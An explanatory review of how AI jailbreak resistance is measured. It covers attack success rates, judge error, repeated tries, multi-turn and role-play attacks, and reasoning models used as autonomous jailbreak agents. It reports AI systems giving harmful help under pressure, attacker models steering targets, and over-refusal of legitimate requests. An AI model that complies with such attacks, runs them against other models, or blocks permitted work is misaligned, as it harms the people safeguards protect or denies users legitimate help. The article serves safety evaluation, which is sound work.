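# Jailbreak resistance under multi-turn, role-play and obfuscation attacks: testing over time and reporting failure rates

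## What a jailbreak is and how failure rates are measured

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. The models in question are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers want them to answer nearly every request but refuse a few, such as those for practical help with weapons or with breaking into other people's computers. Often, a model should help with some requests in a subject and refuse others. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives the example of a model that should help with college chemistry homework but should not help anyone synthesise the chemicals that international law restricts most tightly.

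Testers usually summarize a model's resistance to jailbreaks by its attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced harmful help. This is the model's failure rate, so a lower figure suggests a safer model. But two rates are comparable only if the testers sent similar requests, made the same number of attempts, judged replies the same way and faced the same safeguards. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which model is safer rest on comparisons that don't meet these conditions.

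### How a model comes to refuse

A language model trained only to predict text does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers train it to refuse in a later stage called refusal training. They collect harmful requests, have people or other models rank possible replies with a refusal at the top, and adjust the model so that replies like the top-ranked ones become more probable. This makes refusals more likely, but the model does not check requests against a list, so it may answer an unusually worded request that it would refuse if it were worded plainly.

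In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model against a pool of 180 attack prompts, which an automated attack kept rewriting during training to get past what the model had just learned. Afterwards, that kind of attack succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against a Llama 2 chat model of the same size. The improvement was smaller against attacks that worked in other ways.

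A classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system. The classifier checks the user's prompt on arrival, then checks the reply in batches while the main model writes it. It takes the conversation into account, because a passage that looks harmless alone may look harmful next to the question it answers. To limit computation, a lightweight classifier screens everything and passes only the suspicious cases (about a tenth of traffic in one version) to a more accurate one that needs more computation. An attacker therefore has to get the model to answer and also get that answer past the classifiers. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%.

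Account monitoring tracks users' activity, often after the event. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the protections around the company's Astra model, places offline detection and threat disruption behind trained refusals and classifiers. OpenAI also applies a stricter version of the model's limits to accounts it rates as higher-risk. Someone who needs two hundred tries to get an answer leaves a record of each one, and a company can act on those records. A test that only counts harmful replies doesn't measure the effect of this monitoring.

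Together, these make up the safeguards, which are everything meant to prevent a harmful request from getting a harmful answer. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests safeguards, divides them by function in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards prevent people who can use the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards prevent dangerous users from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective as new jailbreaks appear.

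A test of a bare model measures mainly its refusal training, while a test of a deployed product also measures the safeguards added around the model. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study of commercial models for the technology company Cisco, states that its figures describe the models themselves, not finished products with their own standing instructions and content filters. Such figures probably overstate what an ordinary user could extract from a well-guarded product. They are more accurate for a model that anyone can download, since whoever runs it decides whether to use filters.

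Safeguards could reach a failure rate of zero by blocking everything, but this would cause over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking legitimate requests. Anthropic deliberately accepts some over-refusal. The classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model have a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that they block so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made this band wider than on earlier models. In biology, however, it has since adjusted the classifier to trigger on many fewer harmless requests.

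Making a system more resistant to jailbreaks does not always make it refuse more harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newer system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while its predecessor refused 0.38%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Still, a low failure rate is hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate.

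### Kinds of attack

A harmless secret can illustrate the main kinds of jailbreak. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a new detective novel and has told it not to reveal the murderer. If a reader asks directly who the murderer is, the chatbot refuses to answer.

In a multi-turn attack, the reader spreads her attempt over several exchanges in one conversation. She might ask about each suspect's alibi in turn. No single question reveals the culprit, but after ten of them only one name remains. In a role-play attack, she asks the chatbot to answer as a character or inside a fiction, perhaps as the detective in the last chapter. Obfuscation means hiding the request by encoding, splitting or translating it. She might ask for the culprit's name as a row of numbers, which a filter that searches replies for the name would miss. In a persuasion attack, she gives a plausible reason or claims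 authority, for example by saying she is the proofreader. Attackers can combine all of these.

Any of these attacks may be static or adaptive. A static attack follows a script fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the model's replies. A reader who works through ten questions copied from a forum is running a static attack, even though it takes ten turns. A reader who notices that the chatbot's answers about the butler have become evasive, and asks further questions about him, is running an adaptive attack.

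*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary study in which the testing firm PRISM Eval refined its prompts step by step against a target model, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The firm also found that techniques that succeeded against one system often worked less well against another, so a fixed list of attacks may work well against some models and make the others look safer than they are.

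A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most requests in a harmful domain. Cunningham and colleagues define it as a strategy that consistently gets past safeguards on a majority of the target questions, though researchers choose the threshold for each study. Developers worry about universal jailbreaks more than about a single lucky success because an attacker who has one doesn't need to find a new method for each question.

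### The single-turn test

Most published failure rates come from tests with one prompt and one reply. Testers draw up a list of harmful requests and send each one once, in a fresh conversation, either as it stands or wrapped in an attack. A judge, which can be a person but is often another model, decides whether each reply counts as harmful help. The attack success rate is the share of replies judged harmful, so 8 harmful replies out of 400 give a rate of 2%.

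HarmBench and AILuminate are the usual examples, and their makers had different purposes. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench so that researchers could compare automated attacks, and defences against them, on equal terms. They had found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, and even the length at which testers cut off a model's reply could change the failure rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes that length and supplies 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, along with a judge trained to score replies. A reply counts as a failure if the model did what the request asked or clearly tried to, even if the result is wrong, so the test separates a model's willingness to help from its competence.

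In HarmBench's first large run, which tested 18 attack methods on 33 models, no attack worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no harder to break than smaller ones from the same family. Some attack methods revise a prompt many times before the scored attempt, so a single-turn HarmBench result can still come from an adaptive attacker.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, is for a wider audience. It is meant to guide developers, inform purchasers and support standards bodies and policymakers. Its first version has 24,000 English prompts in 12 categories of hazard. Half of the prompts are for practice, and the rest are kept secret, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test. The prompts imitate two types of user, one who asks straightforwardly and one who knows a few basic tricks, such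 as supplying a misleading context.

A panel of models judges the replies, and the percentage of violations determines a grade from Poor to Excellent. Every grade except Excellent is based on comparison with a reference score from small, openly available models that did well on the same test. Excellent has an absolute limit of 0.1%, or 12 violating replies to the 12,000 official prompts. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted their attacks to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate, so a good grade is evidence only about everyday misuse.

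### Rates per attempt and per request

The word "attack" in "attack success rate" can mean either a request or an attempt. A request is the harmful goal being tested, however it is worded, and an attempt is one try at getting it answered. For example, suppose testers try 100 requests 10 times each. Of the 1,000 attempts, 30 succeed, and those successes are spread across 12 different requests.

The failure rate is 3% per attempt (30 ÷ 1,000) and 12% per request (12 ÷ 100), since 12 of the 100 requests led to harmful help at least once.

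Both figures are correct. The 3% is the chance of getting harmful help by picking one of these requests at random and sending it once. The 12% is the share of these requests that produce harmful help at least once in ten tries. A company worried about casual misuse might look first at the 3%. If it is worried about a patient attacker with a particular goal, the 12% is closer to what it needs.

Neither figure can be worked out from the other. The rate per request would have been 3% if all 30 successes had fallen on 3 requests, 10 on each, and 30% if they had fallen on 30 different requests, but the rate per attempt would still have been 3%. The rate per attempt also doesn't show how uneven the model's resistance is: 88 requests failed every time, while the other 12 succeeded in 30 of their 120 attempts, or one in four. A test that tried each request once would on average have found three of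 those 12 requests and missed the other nine.

The 12% is incomplete without the number of tries, because more tries can only raise it. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They took the number 392 from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for a rival attack. Huang and colleagues had selected the best of 392 replies to each request for their own attack but used a single reply for the rival.

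### What else moves the rate

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, states that jailbreak success depends on the threat model (what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do), the number of attempts, the judge and the safeguards. This list should also include the choice of requests.

Some lists of "harmful" requests include many that are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 prompts from an earlier study, in which models had complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. Many of the prompts asked for nothing that a provider's rules forbid. Of the ten on political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. Scoring models on such a list counts legitimate help as failure, so a model can improve its score by refusing requests it should answer.

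The attacker's means matter just as much. When PRISM Eval's prompts went from 8% to 78%, the model under attack had not changed.

Judges make mistakes in both directions, and the mistakes need not cancel. Write *a* for the true failure rate, *t* for the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and *f* for the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate will then be, on average,

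*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

If a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, a model that truly fails 1% of the time will have a measured failure rate of about 2.9%, and a model that never fails will have one of 2%. At low failure rates, most of the recorded failures may therefore be the judge's errors. Using the same judge for every model does not fix this, because it may misread one model's style more often than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both truly fail half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, but one model's measured rate is 46% and the other's is 60%. Ghosh and colleagues regard judge error as the largest source of uncertainty they observed in AILuminate, large enough that a system's margin of error can span more than one grade. The measured rate also depends on how much usable detail a judge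 requires before it calls a reply harmful.

The remaining choice is which safeguards to switch on, though testers do not always know which are running. Ghosh and colleagues reached some systems through their developers' own servers, which may have been running additional safeguards, so one table of AILuminate grades can mix models with and without them. OpenAI labels some of its Astra results, from a test of whether models attack the computers around them, as measured without cyber safeguards and not representative of normal use. Without such a label, a reader who sees a failure rate fall from one version to the next cannot tell whether the model improved or someone added a better filter.

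## Tests over several turns of conversation

By 2024 several research teams had built defences that brought a model's failure rate close to zero on benchmarks such as HarmBench. Most of their evidence came from single-prompt automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had human testers attack four of these defences over several turns of conversation. Against three of the four, the testers got harmful help on more than 70% of the requests.

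### The 2024 study of human testers

The testers worked for the data company Scale AI and were skilled at getting past refusals. Nearly all of them had tested at least three leading language models before their release. They were native English speakers with university degrees, but only a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or computer security, so most had no special knowledge of the harms in question.

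The testers used a chat window and could not see the model's internals. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages. If the first tester got only part of an answer, a second started over without seeing the first tester's work. A reviewer checked every full success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third tester tried the request. Finally, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the successes that the reviewers had approved and rejected between 6% and 12% of them.

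All four defences protected the same small model, Llama 3 8B. RR and CYGNET alter the model's internal activity to make harmful output less likely. LAT trains the model to behave well even when that activity is disturbed, and DERTA trains it to stop partway through a reply and refuse. The table shows the share of 240 HarmBench requests that the model answered under each kind of attack.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | Human testers |
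|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

The gap is largest for LAT and CYGNET, where attack success rates rose from single digits under automated attacks to above 70% with human attackers. RR did better, though human attackers still succeeded on about half the requests. DERTA was already weak, since one automated attack had succeeded on 35% of requests. CYGNET did better than RR against automated attacks but worse against people.

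Li and colleagues published a dataset of 537 successful jailbreak conversations containing 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 each. The testers could stop after one message, but about 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one. The dataset also covers a model that had undergone machine unlearning, which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge rather than teach the model to withhold it. The testers spent 240 hours trying to recover answers to 43 biosecurity questions from that model, and their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined.

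Li and colleagues caution against using the table to compare human and automated attacks directly. The human testers had several turns and could choose how random the model's replies were, and up to three of them tried each request. Some of the automated attacks had access to the model's internals, which the human testers lacked. CYGNET's zeros come from its developers' own tests, which may have used different standing instructions. The study does show that a near-zero rate under one set of attacks was a poor guide to how these defences would do against a person with half an hour. Some testers also complained of over-refusal. The RR model, for instance, could start producing gibberish in the middle of a harmless medical answer.

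### Why a conversation can succeed where a prompt fails

A chatbot's reply depends on the whole conversation so far. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write this as

*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁),

where *q*ₜ is the user's message at turn *t*, *H*ₜ₋₁ is everything that both sides wrote before it, and *r*ₜ is the reply of the model *M*. In a single-turn test *H* is empty, so the test measures the model in only one of the situations it will meet.

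Li and colleagues point out that developers often train models to refuse using short exchanges of one prompt and one reply. This mostly trains a model to refuse when the harmful purpose is plain in the latest message. An attacker can instead spread that purpose over several messages, so that a filter that checks each message separately finds nothing to block, as with the questions about alibis.

The model's own replies add to the effect. Each reply becomes part of the input to the next, including any premise it went along with or background it supplied. Zhang and colleagues argue that by the time the attacker makes the request explicit, the model's earlier replies may already follow part of the framing, which makes a refusal less likely.

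Not every turn in a multi-turn attack contributes to its success. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) took successful attacks, removed one earlier exchange at a time and had the model answer the final message again. The answer became safe for 47.1% of the removed exchanges and stayed harmful for the rest. Some of the changes may be chance, since a model can answer the same message differently on a second try, but the result suggests that earlier context often affects the outcome.

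A long conversation can also help the safeguards, because ten suspicious questions are better evidence of someone's purpose than one. A medical benchmark from 2026 shows that models vary a good deal in whether they use that evidence.

### Reading a failure rate by turn

*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) extends each of 466 questions that a patient might ask a chatbot into a conversation of four user messages. The first message is the plain question. The next three press for an unsafe answer with tactics such as appeals to urgency, authority or emotion. A judge model scores each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a full violation), and a score of 3 or more counts as unsafe.

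The follow-up messages came from three kinds of attacker. The first used a fixed script. The second kept the script's order of tactics but reworded each message based on the model's reply. The third, a live attacker, was OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, which read the conversation and chose its own tactics. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies at each turn.

| Model and attacker | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
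|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed script | 34.5 | 50.9 | 60.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reworded script | 34.3 | 54.9 | 54.5 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, live attacker | 34.8 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with a classifier, live attacker | 17.2 | 46.1 | 29.0 | 26.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, live attacker | 31.8 | 28.3 | 10.5 | 4.1 |

Rewording the script made almost no difference by the fourth turn. Letting the attacker choose its tactic added about 19 points. Nearly all of the live attacker's gain came with its first follow-up, so reporting only the fourth turn would hide how early GPT-4.1-mini failed.

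At the first turn, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had statistically indistinguishable rates of unsafe replies. By the fourth, GPT-4.1-mini's rate had risen to 78.8% and Claude's had fallen to 4.1%, a 19-fold difference. Claude explicitly described the user's manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth, so persistence seems to have alerted it to the manipulation.

The 19-fold gap is in the rate of unsafe replies *at* turn four, not the share of conversations that produced an unsafe reply *by* turn four. Suppose 30 of 100 conversations produce an unsafe reply at the first turn and 30 do at the second. The rate by turn two is 30% if they are the same conversations and 60% if none overlap. The rate by any turn is at least the highest single-turn rate so far and at most the sum of those rates. Claude's rate by turn four is therefore between 31.8% and 74.7%. GPT-4.1-mini's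 can't exceed 100%, so the gap on this measure is at most about threefold.

The rate by turn four is the relevant figure for someone who wants one unsafe answer, since a safe reply at turn four doesn't undo an unsafe one at turn one. But it is a poor measure of resistance to pressure, because it includes conversations that went wrong before any pressure began. A better measure would use only the conversations that started with a safe reply. The figures in the table imply that at least 67% of those conversations were unsafe at turn four with GPT-4.1-mini, and at most 6% with Claude. So the two models responded to this attacker very differently, even though the ratio of 19 depends on the turn chosen.

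The unsafe rate also depends on the attacker. When GPT-4o-mini played the attacker, about half of its first follow-ups only restated the question. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 attacked another copy of itself, the unsafe rate at turn two was 49.4%, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini attacked. The later turns of the test with Claude as attacker are unusable because Claude increasingly refused to write attacks, doing so in 54% of conversations by the fourth turn, and the software passed its refusals to the target as user messages.

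"Unsafe" is a fairly broad label. Many of the questions are requests for a diagnosis or a dose, and 69.7% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies to the diagnosis questions were labelled unsafe with no attack. If only the top score of 5 counted as a failure, the model's failure rate under live attack at turn four would fall from 78.8% to about 8% (38 of 466 conversations). The judge also received only the latest message and reply, so it could not detect harm that had built up over several turns.

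In a second medical benchmark, *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests Japanese-language conversations, the median safety score also fell, from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models specialised for medicine dropped below 4. Both benchmarks use attackers that try to cause a failure, whereas *TAF-MED* (2026) tests whether a model keeps giving safe advice on medicines when someone who intends to treat themselves asks plausible follow-up questions.

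Sheoran and Hao also tried using GPT-4.1-mini as a classifier. It read each incoming message along with the conversation and, if it detected a risk, added a note for the target model with the type of risk and instructions on how to behave. This cut the unsafe rate at turn four from 78.8% to 26.6%. At that turn, the classifier identified the right category less than half the time, but it missed the danger altogether in only 1.5% of cases. Warnings about the wrong category still seem to have made the target model respond more cautiously.

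However, the classifier raised false alarms on 45 of 100 harmless queries. These came from XSTest, whose safe prompts were chosen because they superficially resemble unsafe ones, so the rate on ordinary patients' questions would probably be lower. A false alarm in this design also only adds an unneeded warning and does not block the question. Even so, a classifier this imprecise would be hard to use in a clinic. Claude Sonnet, tested as the classifier, raised false alarms on 16% of the same harmless queries and missed fewer harmful ones.

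### Which parts of an attack drive its success

Multi-turn attacks differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why one beats another. Zhang and colleagues divide each attack into five modules that researchers can swap one at a time. The attack strategy is the general plan for the conversation, such as a topic or a persona. Prompt generation turns the plan into messages, either all in advance or one by one in response to the model. The evaluation function scores each reply, and prompt refinement rewrites a message that has failed. Flow control determines whether to go on, retry, start again or stop.

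Before comparing modules, they checked how far the test conditions alone could move the results. They ran five published attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first under conditions close to those in the original papers, with up to 50 exchanges per request. They then cut the budget to 10 exchanges with no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed on it. These are the percentages of requests on which each attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5:

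| Attack | Original conditions | Smaller budget | Three judges agree | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo, which starts with a harmless conversation and gradually steers it toward a harmful request, looked weakest at first but ranked second under the strictest conditions. It ranked first on the three other models in this comparison. Foot-in-the-Door hardly needed its large budget, but most of its apparent success came from a lenient judge. Chain of Attack depended on both a large budget and a lenient judge. Budget effects this large have led some to argue that multi-turn attacks work because of retries rather than the conversation itself.

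With budget and judges held fixed, prompt generation accounted for most of the remaining differences between attacks, while refinement and flow control had moderate effects. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, both write each message after reading the model's last reply, which may be why they did well. Repeated runs of one fixed strategy, with some randomness in the wording, eventually did about as well as a pool of separate plans. When Zhang and colleagues combined the best parts of two attacks, the result beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. Developers who test only against attacks as published will therefore tend to underestimate how effective a modest recombination could be.

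### Scripted conversations at scale

Live attacks are expensive to repeat, and no two runs are the same. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead scripted the attacks in advance. Their benchmark has 10,389 conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful requests. By their count, the 2024 dataset of human conversations covers 406.

On GPT-4.1-mini, 74.8% of MultiBreak's scripts succeeded on the first try, compared with 40.2% of the scripts from the human testers. The human scripts were at a disadvantage because people had written them in response to other models' replies. Song and colleagues had also selected MultiBreak's scripts, keeping only the model-generated conversations that worked in most trials on a group of small open models. The high rate shows that attacks found on small models transfer to commercial ones, but it doesn't estimate how often a typical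 multi-turn attack succeeds.

Song and colleagues also compared conversations with single prompts, as Conley and Chang did for fifteen commercial models. For the same requests, conversations succeeded more often than single prompts, and the gap widened with the number of turns. In the categories where single prompts succeeded least often, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 points. But a different system had written the single prompts, and the conversations had been selected for success, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of turns.

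A smaller experiment avoids part of this problem. Song and colleagues took 50 requests from outside the benchmark, sent them as single prompts and then had their generator turn them into conversations of two to six turns. The attack success rate rose from 8% to 20.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 8% to 14.8% on Qwen3 8B and from 14% to 16.8% on a small DeepSeek model. Extending the conversations to seven to ten turns raised the rate slightly on two of the models and lowered it on the third. Conversations still succeeded more often than single prompts, but the difference is much smaller than the headline figure, and some of it may come from rewriting the requests.

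The judges introduce even larger uncertainty. When Song and colleagues ran an older multi-turn benchmark, CoSafe, on GPT-5, one judge marked 0.6% of the attacks as successful and another marked 51.9%. For MultiBreak-style conversations on the same model, the two judges gave 32.4% and 54.9%. A comparison between benchmarks can therefore depend largely on the choice of judge.

Defences designed for conversations help. One of them cut MultiBreak's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 71.0% to 19.4%, and worked best on requests about weapons, fraud and breaking into computers. It had less effect on requests for high-risk medical, legal and financial advice, where harmful answers are harder to tell from useful ones.

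### Reasoning models as attackers

A language model that conducts the attack itself might adapt well, as expensive human testers do, while staying cheap like a script, which can't adapt. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested this in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). Their attackers were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This working isn't shown to the target model, so the attacker can plan in private.

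Four reasoning models were given instructions and a harmful goal, then talked to nine target models for ten turns per conversation without supervision. Each of the four tried all 70 requests on every target, which produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 messages to the targets. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant harmful instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

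The reported success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top-scoring reply in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. For individual targets, taking the best of four attackers, the rate ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 61.43%. The rate per reply was lower. Even in cybercrime, the category with the most failures, only 7.89% of the targets' outputs got the top score. A low rate per reply is expected because many outputs came early in a conversation or after the attack had already succeeded.

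Two control experiments help explain the result. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, the weakest target gave a top-scoring reply to about 4% of them. They then kept the conversation format and instructions but replaced the attacker with DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. On a random subset of the requests, only 4 of 900 replies got the top score, so several turns were not enough without an attacker that could use them. But the second control tested only one non-reasoning attacker, so it can't show that reasoning was the ability that mattered.

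Hagendorff and colleagues also found a simple countermeasure that worked. They attached a fixed note to every incoming message, telling the target to refuse firmly if any earlier message had sought harmful help. With this note in place, 5 of 900 messages from the strongest attacker, DeepSeek-R1, led to a reply with the highest harm score. They leave open how much the note would reduce the model's usefulness for legitimate requests.

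The study's main practical implication is that a developer could afford to repeat multi-turn tests on every new version of a model. Hagendorff and colleagues needed people to write the instructions and check the results, but not to conduct the conversations. Li and colleagues put human testing at orders of magnitude more expensive than automated attacks. At 30 minutes per request, the first attempts on their 240 requests could take 120 hours for each defence. Attackers can make the same saving, and Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become cheap enough for people with no expertise. However, the attacking models in their study needed detailed instructions and failed when told only to jailbreak the target.

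Testers also need to monitor cheap attacker models. Qwen3 235B, the least successful of the four attackers, often revealed its plan to the target or confused its role with the target's, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds after it had succeeded. Sheoran and Hao had the same trouble with Claude. Unless testers detect these lapses and rerun the conversation, they will count each one as a successful defence by the target.

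## Whether conversation or repetition does the work

A ten-turn conversation gives an attacker ten chances to get a harmful reply, so some of the success of multi-turn attacks may come from repetition alone. Yang, Lee and colleagues argued this in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025). They ran automated multi-turn attacks on models from the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini families and compared them with resampling, which means resending a single-turn attack to get a new reply. After they accounted for what an attacker learns from how a model refuses, the conversations worked about as well as resampling.

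They scored replies with StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how useful a harmful reply is, not just whether the model refused. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, set out its formula. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

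(1 − *r*)(*s* + *c* − 2) / 8.

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. A test of repetition needs a graded score because a model that gets the same question many times will eventually give a response that is neither a refusal nor helpful.

Yang and colleagues also found that attacks that worked on one model tended to work on similar models, which makes a newly released model easier to jailbreak. With reasoning models, more reasoning effort often led to more successful attacks, which is surprising because a model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice a harmful purpose.

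If the resampling argument is right, developers could learn much of what they need to know about multi-turn attacks by repeating single-turn tests, which are easier to run. Whether it is right depends partly on the arithmetic of repeated tries and partly on what the attacker does between them.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, so that one result does not affect the next. Each try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

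1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If *p*, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 5%, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is about 40%. A model could fail 5% of the time in a single-turn test and about 40% of the time against a ten-turn attack even if the conversation itself had no effect.

However, *p* in this formula is the chance of success for one request, while a published failure rate is an average over many. Suppose a tenth of the requests succeed half the time and the rest never do. The average is 5%, and ten tries break nearly all of that tenth and none of the rest, or about 10% of all requests. Putting the average into the formula would give 40%, four times too much. Using the average never gives too low a figure, because for a given average, uneven chances can only lower the share of requests that a fixed number of tries will break.

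Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this unevenness in two Llama 2 models. They sent each of 100 harmful requests 49 times at each of 49 settings. The settings varied how the model picks its words, including its temperature, which controls how often it picks less probable ones. The success rate for one try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures many requests became less likely to succeed, but more requests went from almost no chance to a small one. A request with a 3% chance per try has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

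To predict results over many tries, a tester therefore needs to know how the chances vary across requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after *N* tries then falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*ᶜ, where *c* depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. If *c* is 0.4, each doubling of the number of tries breaks about a quarter of the remaining requests.

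Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance, was off by 12.04 points. That method implies that a request that failed all 100 tries will never succeed.

They also found that which attack works better may depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered the letters of a prompt started behind a specially trained attack model but overtook it within 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 92.6% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

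The formula also fails when tries are not independent. If the prompt stays the same and the target always gives its most probable answer, a hundred tries may produce little more than one distinct reply. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment where this happened by accident, and the researchers had to raise the target's temperature and run everything again. They recommend counting the distinct replies to each request. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better with every try, and then the formula will underestimate the risk.

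### What repetition achieves without an attack

Resampling works only if a model's replies to the same prompt differ. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four small open models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the verdict changed between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The rest got the same verdict every time, so here too, the chances varied from prompt to prompt.

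Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, consider a single reply too unreliable to measure a jailbreak. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 requests and drew ten replies to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts from each of 20 open models. They recorded the mean and highest StrongREJECT scores for each prompt. If a prompt scores 0 on nine replies and 0.9 on the tenth, its mean is 0.09 and its maximum is 0.9, and a tester who drew only one of those replies would have a 90% chance of recording the model as safe.

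A jailbreak's high mean score on one model predicted its success on another, and the prediction was better when the two models had similar internal representations of harmless prompts. When Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, jailbreaks written for the imitator worked better on the original. This may explain Yang and colleagues' finding that attacks succeed on similar models. This transfer between models also makes attempts harder to count, because an attacker can practise on an open model and send the target only the prompts that worked.

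Two experiments used repetition without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at an ordinary temperature. Their StrongREJECT-style judge counted no successes on the first try, but 50% of the requests succeeded at least once within 100 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to the same model 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% succeeded. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%, though that study used a different judge. The 83% is also inflated, because Chouldechova and colleagues had found that many of these requests broke no rule. Even so, a jailbreak given 50 tries should be compared with the plain request given 50 tries, and some published attacks might not do better. Neither experiment shows how often a current model would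 comply.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to record a false success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. Even if the model never gave a harmful reply, the measured success rate would be 18% of requests after ten tries and 87% after a hundred. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the measured success rate after 100 tries was 100% with a simple check for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with the StrongREJECT-style judge. When the researchers read the replies informally themselves, they estimated about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

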